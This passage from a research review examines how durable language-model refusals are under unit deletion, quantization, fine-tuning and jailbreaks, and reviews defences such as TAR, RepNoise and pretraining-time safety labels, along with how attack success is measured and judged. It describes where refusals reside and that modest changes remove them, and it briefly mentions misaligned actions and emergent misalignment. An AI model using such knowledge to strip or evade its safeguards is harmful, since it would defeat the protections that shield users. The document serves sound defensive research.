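A token that scores 5 in the aligned model and 10 in the base model gets a 4. Another part penalizes the squared scores of the 100 tokens with the largest gaps. This is slightly odd, because it pulls any negative score up towards zero.

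The more elaborate method also scored 4.4 after training on Dolly, so it did no better than recovery examples on that test. It did slightly better when the response started with harmful text, giving harmful responses 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for recovery examples. Many of the tokens the base model favours are line breaks, brackets and quotation marks. Suppressing them might make a harmful guide harder to continue simply because guides use a lot of formatting, although Bach and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of incomplete safety training.

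### Refusals that use more of the network

Deleting a small share of a model's units can remove many of its refusals. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried to make models depend less on these units by temporarily deleting them during safety training.

The method first ranks units in the MLP blocks by how differently they respond to harmful and harmless prompts that are otherwise alike. It freezes all the safety units identified this way, sets the highest-ranked ones to zero, and trains the rest of the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer safe responses. Every few training steps, it sets the next group to zero. By the end, the model has to refuse without any of the original safety units. The method then restores those units, so the finished model has both its original means of refusing and any that training added.

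Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained four models on 1,000 safety preference pairs and 1,000 harmless examples. They then searched each trained model again for safety units and deleted the ones they found. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and measure how much usable harmful content the responses contain, averaged over 313 harmful requests. Each cell gives the score without the new training, then the score with it.

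| Harm score | Units deleted, method A | Units deleted, method B | Refusal direction suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

The units used in training came from method A, so good results under that method could mean only that the models had adapted to it. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models also improved under method B and under suppression of the refusal direction. Deleting three times as many units with method A raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The models also became more resistant to ten kinds of jailbreak not used in training. Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate (ASR) on them fell from 48.3% to 17.8%.

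Some of the benefit came from the additional safety training itself. In Gemma, DPO with gradual deletion of the safety units reduced the score under method A from 0.71 to 0.23. DPO without deletions reduced it to 0.52, about two fifths of that improvement, and deleting random units during training was hardly better, at 0.50. Deleting all the safety units at the start gave 0.38, worse than deleting them gradually, probably because a model that has lost most of its refusals at once has more to relearn. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran these controls only on Gemma, so the share due to ordinary DPO could differ in the other models.

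These tests also don't directly measure how widely refusals are spread across units. A model that relied on the same number of units but refused with wider margins could do well in them. The resistance to much larger deletions is some evidence of spreading, but a unit-by-unit comparison before and after training would be better evidence.

General accuracy mostly stayed within about three points of the original, although Llama-3-8B lost 3.7 points on a science test. The models refused at most 4 of 100 harmless questions, but they had been trained on 150 similar questions from the same benchmark.

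A defence against one kind of damage doesn't always work against another. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tested Circuit Breaker, an earlier method by Zou and colleagues that trains a model to divert its activations when they start to lead to a harmful answer. It lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 0.81 to 0.16 under method A, but only from 0.84 to 0.79 under method B. This fits the evidence that different methods locate refusals in different parts of a network.

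Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude harmful fine-tuning from their tests. Spreading refusals more widely may not help much against it, because fine-tuning can change every part of the network. Spreading them should be more useful against accidental damage from pruning, which affects only some units, but they tested deliberate deletions instead.

### Less sensitivity to small errors

Quantization adds a small error to nearly every weight. A model could be safe at its original weights but much less safe at nearby ones. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used zeroth-order optimization to try to make safety training account for nearby weights too.

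Ordinary training calculates the gradient by working backwards through the network. Zeroth-order optimization only measures the loss. It picks a random direction $v$ in the space of weights, moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\beta$ each way along it, and compares the two losses:

$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\, v.$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.001 and the loss is 2.003 when $\beta v$ is added to the weights and 1.997 when it is subtracted. The slope along $v$ is $0.006 / 0.002 = 3$, so the update moves the weights opposite to $v$, by an amount proportional to 3. Another random direction then gives another estimate.

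The average of these estimates is the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average loss over weights near $\theta$. For small $\beta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,f(\theta + \beta v) \approx f(\theta) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\sum_i c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the curvature of the loss along weight $i$. High curvature means that the loss rises steeply when the weight moves. Take two models with a loss of 0.1, one with curvatures that add up to 100 and the other with curvatures that add up to 10,000. If $\beta$ is 0.01, their smoothed losses are 0.105 and 0.6. Training on the smoothed loss therefore favours the flatter solution, in which rounding the weights should do less harm. If $\beta$ is extremely small, the extra term almost disappears and the method is just a noisy version of ordinary training.

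Zeroth-order training is slow because one random direction provides little information about a space with billions of dimensions. Liu and colleagues use it only to refine a model after 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They add noise to one layer at a time, quantize one layer at a time, and measure how much each change raises the loss on safety data. They then apply zeroth-order updates to the most sensitive layers.

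The table gives ASRs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with Llama Guard as the judge.

| | Original | After ordinary safety training | After refinement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 8.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Weights at 4 bits | 18.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| Weights and activations at 4 bits | 37.0% | 25.0% | 17.7% |
| Noise added to weights | 22.3% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| Noise added to activations | 37.3% | 26.0% | 23.7% |

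Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. Refinement made a clear difference only when both weights and activations were at 4 bits, and even that difference depends on how responses are judged. With HarmBench's classifier, the attack success rate there fell from 14.7% to 12.3%, or about seven responses if there were 300 requests. The same classifier showed no change when only the weights were at 4 bits. When the weights were noisy, scoring responses against a list of refusal phrases showed a slightly worse result after refinement.

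Searching for sensitive layers to refine doesn't always help, even with quantization, which the search was designed for. With weights at 4 bits, refining without choosing layers gave an ASR of 5.7%, better than the 7.3% in the table. When activations were also at 4 bits, it gave 19.7%, worse than refining the chosen layers.

Liu and colleagues controlled for the extra training. A model trained with 100 ordinary steps and 10 zeroth-order steps had a lower average ASR under every disturbance than one trained with 110 ordinary steps. They also prove that one zeroth-order step narrows the expected gap between the loss at nearby weights and the loss at the exact weights. But the proof assumes that ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, which 100 steps are unlikely to achieve, and it concerns the training loss, not refusals. Refinement added only 13% to the training time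 and needed about a third as much memory as ordinary training.

### Rehearsing later training

Fine-tuning is harder to resist than random errors because it changes the weights in directions that lower some loss. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a training method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates such fine-tuning before release to try to prepare the model for it.

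Its objective has two levels. At the inner level, the developer copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy in a way that might remove the safeguard. At the outer level, the developer changes the original weights so that the safeguard still works in the fine-tuned copy. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run, one can write the objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_A\big[L_{\text{safe}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta).$$

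The first term measures safety after the simulated runs. The second preserves the original model's ordinary abilities, because the model might otherwise become useless.

A developer can protect a model's refusals against a single small fine-tuning step by making the model safer beforehand, or by finding weights where the fine-tuning gradient conflicts less with the gradient for refusals. Ordinary safety training attempts only the first. But someone who fine-tunes the released model can take thousands of steps. Simulating such long runs takes a lot of compute because the developer has to repeat them throughout training, and the simulations still cover only the kinds of fine-tuning the developer thought of.

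The paper tested TAR both for restricting knowledge about weapons and for preserving refusals, and concluded that TAR was the first method to remain robust under the tests considered. That claim depends on how well those tests represent what people would do with the weights.

### Removing the information behind harmful answers

A model might learn to refuse harmful requests while keeping the ability to answer them. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often adds only a small local "wrapper", and that removing it restores the original behaviour. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) therefore tries to remove information that harmful answers need, so that later training has less to recover.

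The method, RepNoise, combines three aims. It makes the model worse at predicting harmful text, preserves its performance on harmless tasks, and pushes its activations on harmful text towards random noise. One can write the loss as

$$L = L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha L_{\text{noise}} - \beta L_{\text{harmful}}.$$

The minus sign rewards a high prediction loss on harmful text, and $L_{\text{noise}}$ is small when the activations resemble random noise. In an ordinary model, the activations after a sentence about locks differ from those after a sentence about alarms, and later layers use the difference to choose the next word. If both sentences produce similar noise, later layers can't use the text's content. RepNoise applies the noise term at each layer because information left intact in one layer could help later training recover the harmful answer.

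Harmful and harmless texts share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so parts of the loss conflict. Replacing activations with noise might even destroy information that the model needs to recognize and refuse a harmful request. The paper also presents RepNoise only as a defence against "in-distribution" harmful fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of harmful data that the developer used to train the defence. Fine-tuning on different harmful data may recover abilities that the noise left intact.

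### How durable the safeguards turned out to be

Later in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that fairly small changes to the later training could defeat safeguards that had looked durable in the original tests. They warned that such tests can easily mislead people and urged researchers to claim protection only against well-defined threats.

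This criticism weakens the evidence for both methods more than the ideas behind them. A test may fail to remove a safeguard because the safeguard is strong, or only because the test used a poor learning rate or too little data. Someone modifying the model can try many runs and keep the one that works, so an average over a few fixed runs overstates the protection.

Researchers have continued to propose defences, including AntiDote, which also trains at two levels. However, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning defences are still vulnerable.

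Making refusals harder to remove may be a more realistic aim than making them permanent. With enough data and computing power, someone could in principle train an existing model to do anything they could train a new one to do, so no setting of the weights can rule out removal. But if removing refusals takes as much work as building the dangerous ability from scratch, the published weights give that person little help. A claim about tamper resistance should therefore state how much training, on what kind of data, the safeguard withstood.

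### Starting in pretraining

Safety training can also begin during pretraining, as Li and colleagues showed by inserting short safety judgements into the pretraining text. They divided each document into passages of about 100 words, and a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters labelled each passage safe or unsafe. They inserted the label directly after the passage. If the passage was unsafe, they also added the end-of-document token, which teaches the model to stop. During instruction tuning, the responses contained similar judgements, starting with one about the user's request.

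They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in this way. They then fine-tuned it and measured its ASR on harmful requests, first with two precautions and then without them. The precautions were mixing about 30 examples from the original instruction tuning into the new data and starting every response with the token that opens a safety judgement.

| ASR after fine-tuning on | School mathematics | Harmful examples |
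| --- | --- | --- |
| With both precautions | 0% | 7.0% |
| With neither | 20.75% | 79.5% |

After harmful fine-tuning, both an ordinary model and SafeLM, whose developers filtered and rewrote its pretraining data, exceeded 75%, even with original tuning examples mixed in. The safety judgements are therefore valuable to a company that runs its own fine-tuning service. Once the weights are public, nobody has to take the precautions, and without them harmful fine-tuning makes the model about as unsafe as the others. Li and colleagues also added a short explanation to each judgement, but this didn't solve the problem.

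Li and colleagues tested whether the judgements had to be in the pretraining data by adding them to another model only during instruction tuning. Both models survived benign fine-tuning with the precautions in place. Under harmful fine-tuning, the model that had learned to write judgements late lost the habit much faster. This is consistent with early training being harder to overwrite, although the model with judgements in pretraining had also seen far more of them. It recognized 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for the other. Its false alarms also rose, from about 2 to about 5 in every 100 responses it flagged.

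Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data and found that much of the benefit survived later training. After identical instruction tuning and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained with these documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model pretrained without them. They also report that the effect persisted after further training on harmless tasks. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

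The documents can also be added late in training. Adding them during about a billion tokens of extra training at the end gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after instruction tuning and DPO, compared with 13.2% for adding them throughout. This makes the method practical for developers who already have a base model, since each full pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on high-end GPUs. But these tests didn't measure refusals of harmful requests, which might not last as well.

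### Declining and not knowing

A model can fail to explain how to make a poison because it refuses or because it lacks the information. The two cases can look similar in an ordinary test, but later training affects them very differently. If the model has the information, training only has to stop the refusal, and a few updates on unrelated harmful examples may be enough. Otherwise, someone has to supply the missing facts, which takes training material about that poison as well as compute.

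Developers can try to create this kind of ignorance by removing dangerous documents before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) argues that such filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Filtering avoids the main weakness of RepNoise, which has to erase information the model has already learned and may leave traces that later training can use. But a developer who later finds a gap in the filter may need to pretrain the model again.

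Filtering can still fail if the remaining data implies the missing facts, as it did in Li and colleagues' invented medical world. They also tried rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings instead of removing them. After benign fine-tuning, the model trained on the rewritten data answered 62.0% of harmful requests, and the model trained on the filtered data answered 43.2%. A model can presumably still learn from a warning which drug causes which outcome.

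A model's lack of knowledge is also a protection only while the model can't get the information elsewhere. If a user pastes a technical document into the prompt or connects the model to a search engine, a capable model may be able to explain and apply what it reads. Refusals are still useful then, because the model can decline to help with the document.

Many harmful requests don't require specialized knowledge. Writing a convincing scam email takes the same skills as writing a polite reminder about an unpaid bill, and harassing someone takes only ordinary language. A developer can't filter those skills out without ruining the model. Filtering is therefore most promising for narrow technical subjects such as biological weapons, while protection against fraud and abuse still depends on training the model to decline.

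## How robustness is measured and what the scores miss

A typical test of whether refusals survive a modification starts with an unmodified model and a set of harmful requests. The researcher picks one change, such as rounding the weights, and applies it at several strengths, for example 8, 4 and 3 bits. At each strength, the researcher measures refusals and utility and compares both with the original model's. Using several strengths shows whether refusals fail before other abilities do. Some changes involve chance, as fine-tuning does when it shuffles the training examples, so the researcher has to repeat them with different random seeds in case a single run is unusually good or bad.

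*SafeStart* (2026) tested mixture-of-experts models running with fewer experts than usual, using the same 472 harmful requests before and after the change. The researchers always took the most probable next token, so random sampling couldn't affect the results. They also reran the original models four times with the requests in a different order. The attack success rate still moved by up to 2.75 percentage points, or 13 responses, because graphics processors don't always give identical results when they handle requests in batches. A change of two points in such a test may therefore have nothing to do with the modification.

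### What 100 requests can show

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5 of 100 requests. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of requests and $z$ is 1.96, a standard formula for the 95% interval (Wilson's) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If a model gives harmful answers to 5 of 100 requests ($\hat p = 0.05$, $n = 100$), the interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. True rates in this range are reasonably compatible with the result, if the requests are a random sample of the ones that matter. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 requests could still have a true rate of 3.7%.

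Now suppose that the model gives 10 harmful answers after a modification. The interval for that rate is 5.5% to 17.4%, which overlaps the first. Overlapping intervals don't settle the question, so it is better to look at the difference, which has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{100} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100}} \approx 0.037.$$

If a model gives harmful answers to 5 of 100 test requests before modification and 10 of 100 after, the difference is 5 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +12. The modification may have doubled the rate of harmful answers or had no effect. With 1,000 requests per model and the same rates, the interval would be 2.7 to 7.3 points, which is clear evidence of harm. A researcher needs about 430 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change from 5% to 10%.

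This calculation treats the two sets of responses as independent. If both models receive the same requests, it is better to count only the requests whose outcome changed. Five refusals might have become harmful answers, with no changes the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would happen about 6% of the time. If instead nine refusals became harmful answers and four harmful answers became refusals, the totals would still be 5 and 10, but a split at least that uneven would happen 27% of the time.

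Researchers often compare benchmark results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used either. *SafeStart* also corrects for its 21 main comparisons, because 21 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 66% chance of producing at least one false alarm. It treats a change as equivalent to zero only if the 90% interval lies within 3 points of zero. This requirement matters for robustness claims because a small test can easily miss a real loss of refusals.

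### Judges that disagree

Checking responses against a list of refusal phrases takes the least computation and always gives the same result, but it counts an unusually worded refusal as harmful and a harmful answer with an apology as a refusal. Searching for other keywords can be just as misleading. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), harmful fine-tuning greatly reduced refusals for every protection method tested, yet a keyword-based harm score fell for two of the methods and stayed the same for a third. The researchers relied on a moderation model instead and reported its score alongside the refusal rate.

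Judges that read the whole response also disagree. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four of them with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses. One was a classifier trained for the HarmBench benchmark, and the others were general language models given short instructions. Precision is the share of responses a judge calls harmful that people also call harmful. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge finds. The last column gives the ASR each judge would report, calculated from Gao's figures.

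| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The same responses could therefore make a model look very unsafe or almost perfectly safe. The three language models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may do much better. The classifier also had an advantage because its developers built this set of responses to validate it.

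Gao suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, which would lower the classifier's 53% to 44%. This works here, but precision depends on how many of the responses are harmful, so a correction that suits a badly damaged model may not suit the original it is compared with. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. If it made errors at the same rates on a model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time, it would report an ASR of about 18%, and the same correction would only lower that to 15%. The real error would probably be smaller, because plain refusals are easier to recognize than many of the responses in Gao's set.

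*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) used 6,642 human labels to check automated judges on responses to jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only responses that another automated judge had marked as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. The result therefore applies to difficult cases, and the same judges should be more accurate in an ordinary test. The labellers also counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked, so a judge that looks for usable information would disagree with them on those responses without being wrong.

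The best safeguard is to have people check a sample of the responses. For *SafeStart*, two people labelled 587 responses without knowing whether the model had been running normally, and agreed on 97.3%. A second classifier also scored the responses.

### Fifty units and a change of wording

Sometimes a modification changes how a model refuses more than whether it refuses. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for the MLP units that control refusals in Qwen3-4B. They measured the refusal gap, which is the average score of words that tend to open refusals, such as "Sorry", minus the average score of words that tend to open compliant answers, such as "Sure":

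$$F = \bar z_{\text{refuse}} - \bar z_{\text{comply}}.$$

They ranked units by how strongly each one affects this gap and how much its activity changes when a harmful request is slightly altered. Removing the top 50 of the model's 350,208 units lowered the gap by 57% on 200 HarmBench requests. Removing 50 random units from the same layers had almost no effect.

Liu and colleagues then sorted the damaged model's responses to 520 AdvBench requests. In 296 cases, the model replaced its stock refusal ("I'm unable to assist with that request") with a warning, for example that hacking is illegal and can lead to prison. They counted only three responses as compliant and said all three contained disclaimers.

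The model did not necessarily decline the other 517 requests. Liu and colleagues classed 96 responses as unclear, and some of these began the story or article the user had asked for. One opened with the title "The Climate Change Myth". The rate of harmful answers could therefore be from 0.6%, if all the unclear responses were harmless, to 19%, if none were. A judge that looked only for the stock refusal might have reported 76%, because it would also have counted warnings as harmful answers.

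In another test in the same paper, removing the top 50 units turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance on the requests used to find those units. That is hard to reconcile with the larger test's 3 in 520, unless the smaller test counted warnings as compliance. Some labels in the larger test may also be wrong. One of the three responses labeled compliant, as printed, says that software for hacking voting systems is illegal and unethical.

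The experiment shows that stock refusals can disappear while much of a model's reluctance to help remains. But it covered only one small model, and the 96 unclear responses would have to be read more closely to determine how much harm the change allowed.

### A fragility score from 13 models

Liu and colleagues also propose a quick way to predict how easily a model's refusals can be disrupted. Let $h$ be the activation that enters the last layer, $m$ what that layer's MLP block adds to it, and $d$ the direction that separates refusal words from compliant ones. The score is

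$$\text{FFN/Skip} = \frac{|d \cdot m|}{|d \cdot h|}.$$

FFN, short for feed-forward network, is another name for the MLP block. If the earlier layers have contributed 10 to the refusal gap and the last MLP block adds 5, the score is 0.5. A higher score means that the choice between refusing and complying depends more on the last MLP block and less on the earlier layers.

Across 13 models from four families, those with higher scores tended to lose more of their refusal gap when the researchers removed 50 units. A straight-line fit explained 81% of the variance in this loss ($R^2 = 0.81$).

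If the 13 models were independent, the 95% interval for $R^2$ would run from about 0.48 to 0.94. The relationship is unlikely to be pure luck, but it could be much weaker than the reported 81%. The models also aren't fully independent, because those from one family share much of their design and training. Liu and colleagues describe their cut-offs as boundaries they observed in the data, so the score still needs a test on new models.

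Models with very different scores can lose the same share of their gap. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.62 and Gemma-3-4B scored 0.20, yet each lost 39%. An appendix gives both numbers for six models, and a line fitted to them explains only about 11% of the variance. Six models are too few to refute the claim, but the fit clearly depends on which models are included. It is also unclear what the score measures. The formula covers only the MLP block, but according to the discussion, the score includes the effect of attention, and a version based on MLP blocks alone explains 52% of the variance. The paper also gives Llama-3.1-8B a score of 0.22 in one place and 0.36 in another.

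A larger problem is that the 81% refers to changes in the scores of a few opening words, not to harmful answers. Qwen3-4B had one of the largest drops in its refusal gap, yet it rarely complied outright. The score also covers only one kind of damage. Removing the units had no effect on the gap in Gemma-2-9B, but this doesn't show that its refusals would survive fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues examine only MLP units, though they cite work in which disabling a single attention head raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 4% to 64%.

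The researchers work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. In a blog post, its research group Unit 42 calls the ratio a candidate for a "quantitative safety fragility score" that would let security teams compare models before any adversarial testing. In the same post, Unit 42 recommends the company's own content filters and security assessment, and doesn't mention how few of the responses were clearly compliant. These are good reasons to wait for an independent replication, though they don't make the research wrong. For now, the score might help a team decide which models to examine first, but it can't replace testing how they behave.

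### Look-alike requests and broken models

A test should use the version of the model that people will run. If a company plans to release a 4-bit model, it should test that file with the software, system prompt and chat template intended for deployment. The test also has to measure refusals directly, because Kadadekar found that scores for writing quality can stay high even when refusal rates fall sharply.

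A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the test also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) uses 140 matched pairs of requests with similar subjects but different intent. One harmless request asks how law enforcement detects fraud. If a modified model refuses both requests in a pair, it may be reacting to the subject. If it answers both, it may have stopped recognizing harm or stopped acting on it. The responses alone can't show which, so Prosvirnin and colleagues also looked for signs of danger recognition in the activations.

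A model so damaged that it writes nonsense no longer refuses, but it may also be unable to help anyone do harm. When Liu and colleagues removed 1,000 units from Llama-3.2-3B, it no longer refused any of the 12 requests it had refused before, but about half of its responses were degraded. Counting only lost refusals would have missed this degradation. A test should therefore score how usable a harmful response is and also measure the model's ordinary abilities.

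### Trying to make the defence fail

Developers of a protection method have little incentive to search for the settings that defeat it. Qi, Wei and colleagues found such settings when they re-examined two methods, TAR and RepNoise. In a fairer test, the evaluator would get a budget and look for the worst result they can find within it.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They applied nine kinds of modification, including benign fine-tuning and several deliberate attempts to remove refusals, and searched 40 settings for each. They kept the most harmful result that lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search found a version of Qwen3-8B whose accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

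Harmful responses were scored from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and plausibility. In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74, and the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added protection scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller test of larger models, Llama-3-70B scored 0.93 after one kind of harmful fine-tuning, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83. Some of that difference may reflect better writing, because the score rewards detailed and convincing answers.

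The search slightly exaggerates the damage, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by chance. The limit on lost accuracy is also imprecise. A model with 45% accuracy is allowed to lose 4.5 points, but a test of 560 questions measures its accuracy only to within about 4 points. These errors are too small to explain worst-case scores this high.

Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with protections that other researchers had added before release. Most protections made little difference to the worst score. TAR, whose developers had called it the first method robust under their own tests, did best and lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the TAR model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 18% before anyone modified it, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of this loss to answers in the wrong format and the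 rest to wrong answers. Some of TAR's apparent safety may therefore come from the model being less capable. Another method, CRL, lowered the average score after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 without this loss of accuracy, but it barely helped against harmful fine-tuning.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven protection methods themselves, and none held up against the full set of modifications. Some did better against a much milder form of harmful fine-tuning. After a search for better settings, a method called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's score under the mild version from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full version, the score was at least 0.82 with every combination they tried. A claim that Booster protects refusals could therefore be true or false depending on how strong an attack the evaluator used.

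A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that papers on protection methods often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful training. When other researchers tested the methods, the best result was resistance to several hundred steps.

*TamperBench* covers refusals but not models that lack dangerous knowledge. Testing those models with many different modifications could support a stronger conclusion. *Deep Ignorance* cites several researchers who argue that a model that withstands all the modifications probably lacks the ability to do harm. The paper describes its own filtering of pretraining data as useful but "not unbreakable".

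Developers of open-weight models could run such tests before release. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) present software for comparing a model with and without its safeguards. They found no public evidence that the leading developers were comprehensively testing what their models could do once those safeguards were removed.
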